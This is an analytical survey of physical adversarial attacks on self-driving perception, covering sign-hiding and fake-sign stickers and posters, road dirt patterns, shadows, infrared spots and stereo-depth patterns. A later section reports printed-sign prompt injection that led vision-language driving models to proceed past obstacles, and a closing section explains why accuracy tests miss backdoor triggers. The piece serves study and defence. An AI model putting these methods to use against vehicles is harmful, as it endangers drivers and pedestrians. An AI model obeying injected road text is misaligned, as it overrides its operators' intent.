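Here d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. The exponent is the number of chances the car gets in each stretch. The hiding attack must work at every chance, while the appearing attack needs to work only once, so with equal values of fᵢ the appearing attack is always at least as successful. With five chances at 50% each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%.

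The group then applied the formulas to measurements of printed stop signs, using detectors to which the attacker had full access:

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Estimated success per approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 scores so low because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and its near-perfect results further away cannot make up for that. The SIB paper's appearing attack fooled the detector in only about a third as many frames as the hiding attack, but still had an estimated success rate of 87.6% per approach.

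The researchers tested the hiding patterns on six detectors other than the ones they had used to compute them. The patterns succeeded in 39.1% of frames on average and in an estimated 12.6% of approaches. At the rate per approach, about four of 30 combinations would succeed, so the two successes they saw on the cars are not surprisingly few.

The formulas assume that each chance is independent of the last, which is doubtful. The sticker, the sunlight and the camera stay the same throughout an approach, so a pattern that works at 20 metres will often work at 19. If every chance in an approach had the same outcome, the sticker in the example would still succeed 90% of the time and the poster 10%. Real approaches must lie between full independence and this case, so the formulas probably exaggerate the effect of memory.

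Neither formula covers a car mistaking one sign for another. Whether that happens depends on what the software does when it detects a different sign later in the approach. The attack has to work from far away if the software keeps its first reading, or close to the sign if it switches to the latest one. Wang and colleagues did not test this on the cars, so their study does not show whether a sticker could make a recent model display a speed limit at a stop sign.

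### Memory or failure to transfer

Spatial memory alone does not explain the results. C1 had no spatial memory and was not fooled by any sticker, while C2 had it and was the only car that any sticker fooled. If memory were the main obstacle to the attacks, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool.

The comparison between the two cars has a weakness. An attack on the stop sign function counted as a failure whenever the car displayed the sign before passing it. If even a brief display counted, the stickers had to work throughout the approach on C1 too, whether or not it kept detected signs in memory.

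The results within C2 are more informative because only the pattern changed, while the function and its memory stayed the same. RP2 worked against C2 when the pattern was computed on one network but failed when it was computed on the other. The difference must therefore come from how well each pattern transferred to C2's detector.

The slow test speed supports the same conclusion. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, so a camera that needs one second to store a sign has about 13 chances on each approach. If these chances were independent, a sticker would have to hide the sign with about 98% probability each time to have even a 50% chance of succeeding on all three approaches. Two patterns succeeded on all three, so they must have hidden the sign from C2's camera almost completely at every distance. The signs that fooled Morgulis and colleagues' car on nearly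 every lap were similarly consistent.

Most patterns probably fail because they do not transfer to a given camera. Some of the others probably fail because they work from only part of the approach, and the car remembers the sign once it has detected it. At normal speeds a car has fewer chances to detect the sign (about two in the last 30 metres at 30 mph), so a few of the patterns that failed on the roof might succeed on a street.

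### From a missed detection to a missed stop

Whether a car that brakes by itself stops in time also depends on when its software detects the sign. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs from the roadside at distances of 45 to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors found them. They then fed those detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, route planning and speed control. None of the five combinations of attack and detector they took from earlier work made the simulated car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although one of the attacks, RP2, had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector, YOLO v2.

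That success rate, which *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites in its case for testing complete systems on real hardware, is misleading because the average counts all distances beyond 20 metres as successes for the attack. YOLO v2 never detected the clean stop sign from that far away. Calculated the same way, the miss rate for the clean sign was 66%. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

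The other attacks failed mainly because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 mph the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop. YOLO v3 still detected the sign with SIB on it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was already tracking the sign when it had to start braking.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, under the name SysAdv, to concentrate on the distances that determine whether the car can stop. They also corrected the mix of sign sizes used in training. Earlier attacks were trained on small and large images of the sign equally often, but when a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears small for most of the way and large only briefly. The number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s².

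With both changes, the car drove past the stop line in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero. The rate ranged from 10% for FTE against YOLO v5 at 25 mph, which needed a further adjustment, to 100% for the same attack at 35 mph. Each figure comes from ten simulated runs, and the attacker had full access to the detector.

Even the original result of zero violations depended on how hard the car could brake. In a further test at 35 mph, the older version of FTE caused no violations when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, which stops it in about 20 metres. When the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, which stops it in about 36 metres, the same attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker and 50% with another.

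With the redesigned FTE, YOLO v5 still detected the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 metres, but by then it was too late to stop. In the parking roof test, this would have counted as a failed attack, because the stop symbol would have appeared before the car passed the sign. A test based only on the dashboard display can therefore underestimate the danger of a hiding attack to a car that brakes by itself.

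### False signs on two production cars

Spatial memorisation suggests that fake signs are the greater threat. In a UC Irvine statement about the four-car study (2025), its lead author said that this memorisation makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". According to the statement, some vehicles can also detect signs that do not exist, but the study tested only hiding attacks on cars, and its figures for fake signs come from research detectors.

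*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on two production cars from unnamed leading brands. The researchers used an image generator and the YOLO v5 detector to compute pictures that look like street art or advertising logos but are detected as road signs. They printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove the cars past them. One poster was designed to be detected as a 5 km/h limit sign and another as a "children crossing" sign. The researchers placed the posters in front of the car or to the side, made ten runs in each arrangement, and cleared the car's memory between runs. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

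This is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks. The memory effect probably explains part of the difference, but the cars, posters and method also differed, so comparing the two studies can't show how much memory contributed.

Ma and colleagues report no test of an ordinary poster on the same cars. That control would be useful because a picture with roughly the shape and colours of a sign might fool a camera even if it was not computed to do so. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for clean signs. The group did run a digital version of the control, in which they removed the part of the calculation that targets the detector. The success rate fell below 1%, so resemblance alone was not enough, at least on research detectors.

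In a driving simulator, one of the new posters made the car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs. Older posters, including SIB's, never did. The detector recognised the SIB poster only from about 15 metres, too late for the car to react, but recognised the new one from 30 metres. A single detection may therefore put a false sign on the dashboard without making the car stop.

### How closely a pattern is tied to one network

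Ma and colleagues also measured how much older patterns depend on the network used to create them. In digital tests, the SIB poster fooled YOLO v3, its original network, in 98.6% of cases, but it fooled YOLO v4 and YOLO v5 in less than 1% and Faster R-CNN in 20.4%. The team's own pictures succeeded in 82.2% of cases on their original network and in 42% to 100% on seven others. Depending on how it is made, a computed pattern can therefore be almost useless on a closely related detector or work on most detectors.

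Ma and colleagues say the older methods fall short because they adjust individual pixels, which lets a pattern exploit quirks of a single network. Their generator produces larger, recognisable shapes and colours, which different networks are more likely to process in similar ways.

Simple shapes may transfer for the same reason. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers put two printed RP2 bars on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances, all under 5 metres. They had not computed the bars on the four networks they tested, yet the standard versions of those networks misread the sign in 10 of 16 cases. The bars covered about 19% of the sign, and the experiment had no plain bars for comparison, so some of the errors may come from covering part of the sign.

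Tests on cars gave similarly mixed results. McAfee's tape worked on two Teslas with the same camera but not on a newer Mobileye system, and the two patterns that fooled C2 had no effect on C1's stop sign function. The posters by Ma and colleagues are the main counterexample, although each design only had to work on the brand the group tested it on.

### Malicious use on public roads

Neither these studies nor the news reports about them describe anyone maliciously using an altered sign to fool a car on a public road. McAfee called its own work "highly academic". In February 2026, The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* described a newer attack that uses printed commands to mislead experimental driving models, and said it was not necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet.

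This absence is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A driver who sees the wrong limit on the dashboard will probably blame the camera or the map, and has little reason to go back and inspect the sign. A failed attempt would leave only a sticker that looks like vandalism. The results above also limit what an attacker can do. Most stickers fail on most cars, the attacker cannot choose which model drives past next, and in most cars a driver can still read the sign and overrule the display.

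The tests on production cars all used tape, stickers with computed patterns or printed posters, and none involved a planted trigger. To test for one, researchers would need to know what mark to look for or have access to the car's neural network, and manufacturers don't give outsiders either one.

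## Other physical attacks on driving perception

Cars also use cameras to find the lane and estimate distances, and some experimental driving systems read any text in view. Researchers have interfered with all three from outside the car, using marks on the road, light, repeated patterns and printed words. Unlike the RP2 experiments, several of these studies compared their attack with a plain or random alternative, so they give better evidence of how exact a trigger has to be.

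### Stickers and dirt patterns on the road

Lane centring software detects the lane lines in the camera image, plots a path between them and steers along it. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported that stickers on the road made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* adds that the lab used three stickers and a Model S 75. It also reports that the lab could steer the car remotely after hacking its software, but this was a separate finding, and the sticker attack required no hacking.

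According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, Tencent first found that Autopilot handled imperfect lane lines well, presumably because Tesla trained it on broken and partly hidden ones. But software that can recognise a worn line from a few traces may also mistake a few stickers for a line. This suggests that many sticker arrangements would work, although Tencent's statement gives no success rate or comparison with other arrangements. Tesla replied that the test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time.

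In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time drivers take to react to a road hazard. They note that Tencent had used a stretch of road without lane lines, where lane centring is not meant to work. They instead attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, on roads with normal lane lines. The trigger was a large patch on the road with a grey pattern that looked like dirt. The patch left the real lane lines visible and was always darker than they were.

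OpenPilot can turn the steering by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second, so one misread frame moves a car at 45 mph sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The pattern therefore has to work in many frames in a row. The camera's view in each frame depends on how far the car has already turned, so the researchers included a model of the car's motion in the calculation. In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, the digitally added patch succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, after 0.9 seconds on average.

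As a control, they tried plain white lines in the same area of road. For each scenario, they tested every straight line between points spaced 20 centimetres apart along the two ends of the patch and kept the most successful one. They also tried a pattern computed without the motion model.

| Length of patch | Computed with motion model | Computed without it | Best plain line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
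| 18 metres | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 metres | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 metres | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

A 12-metre pattern had to be quite exact, since even a computed one failed if the calculation left out the car's motion. But a plain 36-metre line was enough in more than half of the scenarios, so a larger trigger can be less exact. The dirt patterns were also partly specific to one network. When Sato and colleagues tried them on other versions of OpenPilot's lane detector, the patterns worked 63% of the time on average.

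The researchers tested the printed patch only at one-twelfth scale, on a printed road filmed with OpenPilot's own camera. The software steered 24.5° to the left, close to the intended 23.4°, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch. In a separate test, they fed the false lane lines directly into the software on a real Toyota Camry travelling at 28 mph. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. This test shows how a car behaves once it has the wrong lane lines, but not whether a printed patch would produce them at that speed.

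Posters on the road surface can also make detectors report objects that aren't there, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras.

### Shadows and projected light on signs

A shadow can change how a sign looks without anyone touching it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, simulated a shadow by digitally darkening one triangle on each sign. They attacked the same two classifier designs as the RP2 group, using only the classifiers' output scores. With a shadow of average darkness, LISA-CNN misclassified 98.2% of its test images and GTSRB-CNN 90.5%. With a faint shadow, which left 70% of the lightness, the rates fell to 72.7% and 66.7%.

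A simple shape is enough. Using nine-sided polygons instead of triangles raised the success rate by less than 2 percentage points on LISA-CNN and by about 7 on GTSRB-CNN. Successful searches took an average of 91 attempts on the first network and 127 on the second. If those attempts had been random guesses, roughly one triangle in a hundred would work. The real share may be smaller because the program learned from earlier attempts, but these results suggest a far larger activation set than that of a trigger that only one pattern in billions can match.

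For the outdoor test, Zhong and colleagues used cardboard to cast a shadow on a 25 mph sign and moved a camera towards it. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames and output "speed limit 35" in 96% of them. The researchers cropped every frame by hand and tested only this one sign outdoors. The attacker also has little control over which wrong label the classifier outputs, even if that label stays the same for most of the approach.

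The position of the sun limits when such a shadow works. In a simulation with eight German signs and a fixed piece of cardboard, the attack lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. The classifier labeled one 30 km/h sign as 80 for about two minutes, then as 20 for 45 seconds, and then correctly again. An inspector arriving an hour later would find nothing wrong with the sign.

Several other attacks use artificial or reflected light. Gupta and Passerone describe one by Hsiao and colleagues, who used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier read as 80. Another, GhostStripe, uses light-emitting diodes that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record a frame row by row, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes in the image. "Phantom" attacks use an electronic display to show a false speed limit or a pedestrian. The attacker doesn't need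 to compute a pattern because the display shows the object that the car is meant to detect.

A patch can also use the car's own headlights. *WIP: Adversarial Retroreflective Patches* (2024) describes patches made of material that reflects light back towards its source, which makes them particularly effective at night. They need no powered equipment on site. They have little effect by day, so they are another kind of trigger that depends on a second condition.

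### An infrared spot with a random control

Projected light is hard to see on a bright day, and drivers can notice it when it is visible. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used an infrared laser, which people cannot see. A camera without an infrared filter records the laser light as a coloured spot, often purple. Some self-driving cars use cameras without this filter because they work better in the dark. Cars with the filter should be largely immune to the attack.

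The trigger was always a round spot. The program chose only its size, brightness and position, so there was no fine pattern to get right. In an indoor test on real signs, the optimised spot made all the networks misread or miss the sign every time. For comparison, the researchers also aimed the laser at random parts of the signs. These are the success rates of the random spots:

| Network | Stop sign | 25 mph sign |
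|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, trained on the ARTS collection of US signs | 0% | 60% |
| Classifier trained on ARTS | 0% | 64% |
| Second detector | 0% (YOLOv3) | 100% (Faster R-CNN, other training data) |
| Second classifier | 20% (trained on GTSRB) | 10% (trained on LISA) |

The spot had to be the right size and in the right place on the stop sign, but almost any spot on the speed limit sign fooled one of the detectors. The spots computed for the speed limit sign also transferred every time to three other types of classifier, whereas only one of six such transfers worked on the stop sign. Sato and colleagues attribute this to the spot standing out less on red than on white.

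The researchers then put the camera in a car and drove it towards the signs from 12 metres away, at 5 to 13 km/h, by day and at night. With their main car camera, the classifiers misread the sign in 80% to 100% of frames. The wrong label often differed from the one the simulation predicted. For the speed limit sign at night, the two matched in no more than 31% of frames. An attacker could therefore cause an error fairly reliably, but could not reliably make the classifier read a particular speed limit. A spot optimised against YOLOv3 at 6 metres worked every time at that distance but never at 4, 5 or 7 metres.

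Newer infrared attacks are designed to give the attacker more control. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports success rates averaging over 90% from almost all the camera positions tested, and includes drives past a sign at 10 and 30 km/h. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses an infrared persistence-of-vision display, in which fast-moving lights blur into a picture. All of these attacks require someone to place a light source near the sign.

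### Repeated patterns and false distances

A stereo camera has two lenses a short distance apart. For each point in the left image, the software looks for the matching point in the right image and measures how far it has shifted. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones:

distance = focal length × gap between lenses ÷ shift

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the gap is 0.3 metres. An object that shifts by 30 pixels is 10 metres away. But if the object has identical stripes every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels will match almost as well. The software may then put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres. *DepthVanish* (2025) states the general rule:

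C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

C measures how badly point x matches at shift d, s is the spacing of the pattern, and n is any whole number. A point in a repeated pattern therefore has several good matches instead of one.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes attacks based on this ambiguity. Sara Rampazzi, who had also worked on the infrared laser study, led the research. Her team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear close enough to the system behind it to trigger braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A small pattern was enough, and ordinary objects such as a striped fence can have the same effect.

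These findings suggest a broad trigger, since a regular fence is not a pattern computed to fool a model. But the university's announcement gives no success rates, and *DepthVanish* found that repetition alone is not always enough. When a pattern was simply repeated within a patch, a model estimated the patch's distance at 7.1 metres, very close to the true 7 metres. The patches worked much better with regular gaps between the repeated pieces. The two results are compatible if the pattern's spacing and surroundings matter, and if some depth models handle repetition better than others.

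*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also supports the idea that a broad class of patterns can work if they meet some requirements. It searched for useful types of pattern instead of optimising each pixel, and found that repeated blocks, many gaps and sharp edges mattered most. It then tested patches with different textures in the blocks, using a ground vehicle that drove up to them and stopped 2 metres away. The pattern's structure seems to matter more than its exact texture.

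Making a whole car disappear from the depth map takes more precision. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a car with a computed texture that makes it blend into the background. The texture had little effect unless the calculation kept it consistent between the left and right views. The researchers tested its effect on driving in simulated traffic with Baidu's Apollo software.

Light sources can create false distances without any pattern. In *DoubleStar* (2021), two beams shine into a stereo camera. The software matches the glare from one beam in the left image with the glare from the other beam in the right image, and calculates the distance to an object that isn't there. The shape of the glare matters less than the positions of the lights and the camera, so the attacker needs correctly aimed equipment on site.

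A system with one camera estimates distance from the appearance of the scene. It has no second image to compare, so repeated patterns do not create the same ambiguity as they do for a two-camera system. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) reports that flat patches work against single-camera systems only over a limited range of distances and angles, so its attack uses a texture computed for the entire surface of a vehicle.

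### Printed instructions to driving models

A vision-language model that chooses a car's next action can read signs, and it may treat the words on them as instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instruction in the model's surroundings instead of typing it in. Unlike a planted trigger, it does not require tampering with the model's training.

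*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on DriveLM, a system that answers a series of questions about six camera views and then chooses an action. The researchers digitally added signs with short commands to the images. On images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 81.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% without a sign. The open-weight model InternVL chose it in 51.3% of cases with a sign and 33.1% without one, so the attack had a much smaller effect on InternVL than the 51.3% success rate suggests.

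To find suitable signs, a language model proposed up to ten phrases and received feedback on which ones worked. An optimiser then chose a phrase and its colours. Burbano and colleagues measured the two parts separately, using a version of the DriveLM test in which the attacker always wanted the car to proceed:

| Version of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase from the list, optimised colours | 58.3% | 43.1% |
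| All phrases on the list, plain colours such as black and white | 66.2% | 50.6% |
| Optimised phrase and colours | 84.2% | 55.2% |

The language model had generated the phrases on the list for this purpose, and one picked at random worked more than half the time on GPT-4o, so the attacker does not need one exact wording. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, two short commands to drive on failed, but one of them worked after a slight change of colour. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, although the paper shows only one example of each.

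Appearance mattered more when a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. Plain signs misled GPT-4o in 25.5% of cases, and fully optimised ones did so in 72.8%. In a third task, in which a drone had to find a particular police car, plain signs with suitable words succeeded 86.5% of the time, but an unsuitable phrase never worked, even in optimised colours.

A readable instruction works because the model reads it correctly and then gives it too much authority, whereas a computed texture has no meaning and may fail on another network. Using a different font or a synonym changes thousands of pixels but can leave the meaning intact, so the activation set is easier to describe by what the words mean than by what the sign looks like.

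The team also tried a computed texture on the drone landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the success rate from 0% to only 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. These results fit the explanation, but the team tested the patches on a third model, LLaVA, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for the signs.

For a physical test, the researchers put a printed sign on or beside an obstacle in front of a small robot car. The rate at which GPT-4o told the car to proceed rose from 4.3% to 87.8% with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision but treated the sign as meaning it was safe to proceed. The researchers tested the models on photographs taken from the robot's position in varying light, not on road drives. GPT-4o dates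 from 2024, so these rates may not apply to newer models.

People can also read the sign, so the attack is easier to notice than an infrared spot. But a driving system cannot ignore all text, because road workers use written signs to redirect traffic. The system has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation and whether to trust the person giving it.

### Exact patterns and broad classes

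The table compares the main attacks. "Equipment" means something that has to stay near the road while the attack is working, other than a sticker, patch or printed sign.

| Attack | Has to be fairly exact | Can vary | Equipment on site | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False lane line | Not established | Probably the arrangement | None | Moving Tesla |
| Dirt pattern on the road | Pattern, if the patch is short | Light, position of the car | None | Miniature road; real car with false lane lines fed in |
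| Shadow on a sign | Position, time of day | Shape | Object that blocks the sun | Camera moving towards a sign |
| Infrared spot on a stop sign | Position, size, sometimes distance | No fine pattern needed | Laser | Camera in a car at up to 13 km/h |
| Infrared spot on a speed limit sign | Little, on some networks | Position | Laser | Camera in a car at up to 13 km/h |
| Repeated pattern on an obstacle | Probably spacing and gaps | Texture | Projector, or none if printed | Real vehicle at a test site |
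| Printed instruction | Meaning, and sometimes colours | Wording, language | None | Small robot car |

Of these tests, only Tencent's showed a physical trigger changing the course of a full-size moving car. The laser study also used a moving car, but only to carry the camera, and the networks' mistakes did not affect its steering or brakes.

The broadest triggers exploit something many systems share. Repeated stripes create ambiguity for any method that compares two images, and any model that takes instructions from text could follow the wrong ones. The short dirt patterns are narrower because they depend on how a particular network responds over a particular series of frames.

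## Why accuracy tests miss narrow triggers

Developers usually judge a sign reader by its clean accuracy on a set of test images. If a network fails whenever a dark block covers part of a sign, such a test may reveal the flaw, because a few of the pictures may happen to show one. If it fails only for one particular sticker, the test almost certainly won't. The argument has four steps:

1. A test set is a sample of the signs that cars ordinarily meet.
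2. Signs with a working trigger are very rare among them.
3. A sample of the usual size seldom contains anything that rare.
4. If it does contain one, the error looks like any other error.

The step from rarity to absence is simple arithmetic. The rest depends on how networks behave and what people stick on signs.

### The chance of meeting a trigger

Let p be the probability that a test image shows a working trigger, and n the number of images. Each image has a probability of 1 − p of not showing one, so the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

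chance of at least one triggered image = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 12,630 test images. If one image in a million shows a working trigger, the chance that the test set includes any is about 1.3%. A test set would need about 3 million images to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the trigger appears in a small fraction p of images, the number needed for that 95% chance is roughly 3 ÷ p, so a trigger ten times rarer needs a test set ten times larger.

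The formula treats every image as a separate draw, so it overstates the chance that GTSRB includes a trigger. The benchmark has 30 photographs of each physical sign, so its test images show only 421 signs. A sticker stays on its sign, so if one sign in a million has a working trigger, the chance of including one is about 0.04%. But a sign with a trigger could cause up to 30 errors instead of one.

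A single error would be hard to notice. GTSRB-CNN, one of the networks that the RP2 group attacked, had a clean accuracy of 95.7%, or about 540 errors on a test set of this size. One more error would lower the accuracy by 0.008 percentage points, while chance alone could easily move it by 0.35 points in either direction, even if all the images were independent.

A developer is more likely to notice a trigger by looking through the errors by hand, because a clear picture of a stickered stop sign that the network labelled "speed limit" would stand out. Grouping the errors by physical sign also helps, since one bad sign can cause several errors, as the overexposed right-of-way sign did in the 2011 competition. Errors caused by a trigger are easier to spot when the network makes few other errors, but higher accuracy doesn't make the test set more likely to contain the trigger.

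### How many patterns count as the same trigger

Counting patterns gives a first idea of how rare a trigger could be. The sticker of 10 by 10 black or white cells from the earlier example has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible patterns. Suppose a network responds to one of them and tolerates up to ten wrong cells. The number of patterns that work is

C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 10) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong cells out of 100. That is 19 trillion patterns, but only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the total. A tester who tried a million random patterns a second would need about 1,400 years for an even chance of finding one that works.

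The result depends heavily on the tolerance:

| Wrong cells tolerated | Share of all patterns that work | Random patterns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.4 billion |
| 30 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 76,000 |
| 40 | 2.8% | 104 |

A random pattern matches the trigger in about 50 cells by chance, so a network that tolerates 40 wrong cells needs only a slightly better match. A tester cannot determine by counting which row applies to a real network.

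A network is likely to tolerate more variation in a trigger than the trigger's designer might want, because networks generalise, giving similar answers to similar pictures. Sun and colleagues found that a poisoned classifier can also respond to patches its attacker never chose. The camera can also make different patterns look the same. When a sticker is only three pixels wide in the image, its 100 cells blur into nine pixels, and the network cannot distinguish patterns that produce the same nine pixels. Real activation sets may therefore be much larger than the first row suggests, although we can't tell from this evidence how much larger.

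### Stickers on ordinary signs

On real roads, the probability that matters for a test is

p = share of signs with a sticker × share of those stickers that work as a trigger

Suppose one sign in 100 has a sticker, and one in 10,000 of these stickers works as a trigger. Then p is one in a million, as in the calculation above. But if any plain yellow note works as a trigger, and one sticker in 50 is a plain yellow note, p is one in 5,000. A test with 12,630 different signs would have a 92% chance of including at least one sign with a trigger, while GTSRB, with 421 signs, would have a chance of about 8%.

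These shares are invented, and experiments with everyday stickers give only a rough limit on the real shares. When Bayzidi and colleagues put up to five random stickers on each sign, the accuracy of their 11 networks barely fell. This suggests that harmful arrangements of ordinary stickers are uncommon for networks without a planted trigger. But if one arrangement in 500 caused an error, average accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, so these results don't show that harmful arrangements are as rare as one in a million.

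### What errors under random noise reveal

Sampling may still give a tester some indirect evidence about computed patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that a model's error rate when random noise slightly changes every pixel largely predicts the size of the smallest change an optimiser needs to produce a wrong label.

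The relationship is exact for a linear classifier, whose correct and wrong answers lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel value, and the classifier misreads a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture. The distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1% it is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from the original. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. This is because random noise spreads its changes over 3,072 directions, most of which do not lead towards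 the boundary, while an optimiser can move straight towards it.

A test can find no errors even when one lies close to the original picture. If noise caused an error only once in a million pictures, a test with 12,630 noisy pictures would probably find none. Yet by the formula, the nearest error would be only 0.48 away from the original, about 12 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

Most of the measurements by Ford and colleagues were close to the linear prediction, even though neural networks are not linear. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The linear formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an optimiser found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the optimiser found an error at 0.024.

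A theorem about random noise limits how far most noisy copies of an image can be from an error, for any classifier, linear or not. Suppose the copies are made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the classifier misreads a share μ of them, and μ is less than half, then at least half of the copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had proved a related limit for a simple artificial data set, connecting the error rate with the average distance to the nearest error.

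Testing with noise therefore takes little effort and can warn that a defence may not work. Ford and colleagues applied it to several published defences that had turned out not to work, and none of them had improved accuracy under noise either. Running this test at the time would have given researchers a reason to doubt those defences.

The evidence is weaker for stickers, since these experiments made small changes across whole pictures. Suppose a sticker covers 5% of a 32 by 32 picture and changes each value there by 0.5. It moves the picture by about 6.2, slightly further than the noise in the example, but all of the change is in one small area. Random noise practically never produces such a patch, so testing with noise would not reveal a planted trigger that responds only to one.

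The theorem implies that a network that makes errors under noise has other errors nearby, but it does not rule out a working sticker when a noise test finds no errors. A network can also become more resistant to small computed changes without becoming more accurate under noise, as Ford and colleagues found with a digit-reading network.

### Searching instead of sampling

Testers can search for a trigger efficiently if the score for the wrong label rises a little with every cell that matches it. They can start with any pattern, change one cell at a time and keep each change that raises the score. In the grid example, this completes the pattern after 100 trials, while random guessing takes about 10¹⁷ attempts when the network tolerates ten wrong cells.

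Accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, so a sticker that almost fools the network gets the same result as one that has no effect. A tester who records the network's scores can see whether a change to the sticker brought it closer to fooling the network. But if the scores stay flat until the pattern is almost complete, the tester still has to guess which changes to make.

Bayzidi and colleagues showed that even a crude search can find sticker positions that greatly reduce accuracy. Their program added stickers one at a time and tried 100 random positions for each, so placing five copies of one sticker took 500 trials. Testing every combination of 100 possible positions for each of five stickers would take 10 billion. When the stickers were chosen separately for each network, average accuracy over five types of sign fell to between 8.6% and 38.6%, depending on the network.

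The sampling argument applies only to tests that count errors on a sample of ordinary pictures. Narrow triggers escape those tests, but a developer with access to the network can run others.

### A rare input that somebody chooses

A failure rate is useful for estimating harm when the flaw doesn't affect which inputs the system sees. Rain, for example, falls on signs regardless of how well a car reads them. If one sign in a million triggers an error and a car passes 50 signs a day, it will meet such a sign about once every 55 years on average.

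An attacker changes the calculation by putting the sticker on a sign. Suppose 10,000 cars a day pass a certain stop sign, 5% of them use the vulnerable network, and the sticker works on 80% of approaches. The cars will then misread the sign about 400 times a day:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 400

The risk of an attack depends on whether somebody wants to place the sticker, whether they can find a pattern that works, how many passing cars are vulnerable and how often the pattern works on them. It does not depend on the one-in-a-million figure.

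The narrowest triggers are practically only a risk when someone uses them deliberately. If a billion cars each read 100 signs a day, and every sign had a new random grid on it, the cars would together encounter the trigger that tolerates ten wrong cells about once in 1,800 years. Making a trigger narrower reduces accidental errors without making it less useful to someone who knows the pattern.

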